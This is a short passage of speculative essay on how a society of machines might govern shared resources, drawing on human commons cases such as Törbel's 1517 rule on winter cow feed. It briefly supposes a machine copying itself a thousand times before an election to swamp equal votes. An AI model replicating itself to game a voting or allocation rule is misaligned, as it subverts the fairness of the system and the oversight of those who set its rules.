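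Unequal power already causes trouble among people. In some of the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, users had a formal right to change the rules, but powerful local figures made the decisions. Those figures still depended on everyone else, as the Mamluk sultans depended on farmers. Among machines, a difference in strength might be large enough to remove the restraint that this dependence imposes, and we can't tell from the human cases what would happen then.

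Copying has no human counterpart, and it would upset any rule that gives each member an equal vote or share, because a machine could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election. Törbel's rule from 1517 suggests an answer. The villagers based each family's share on how many cows it could feed through the winter, because cows were fairly easy to acquire but the land that produced winter feed was not. A machine society could give out votes or energy according to something equally hard to multiply, such as the hardware a machine had contributed, so that a thousand copies on one computer would together get no more than a single machine. The oldest and best-equipped machines would then hold most of the power, much as Törbel's rule favours families with plenty of hay.
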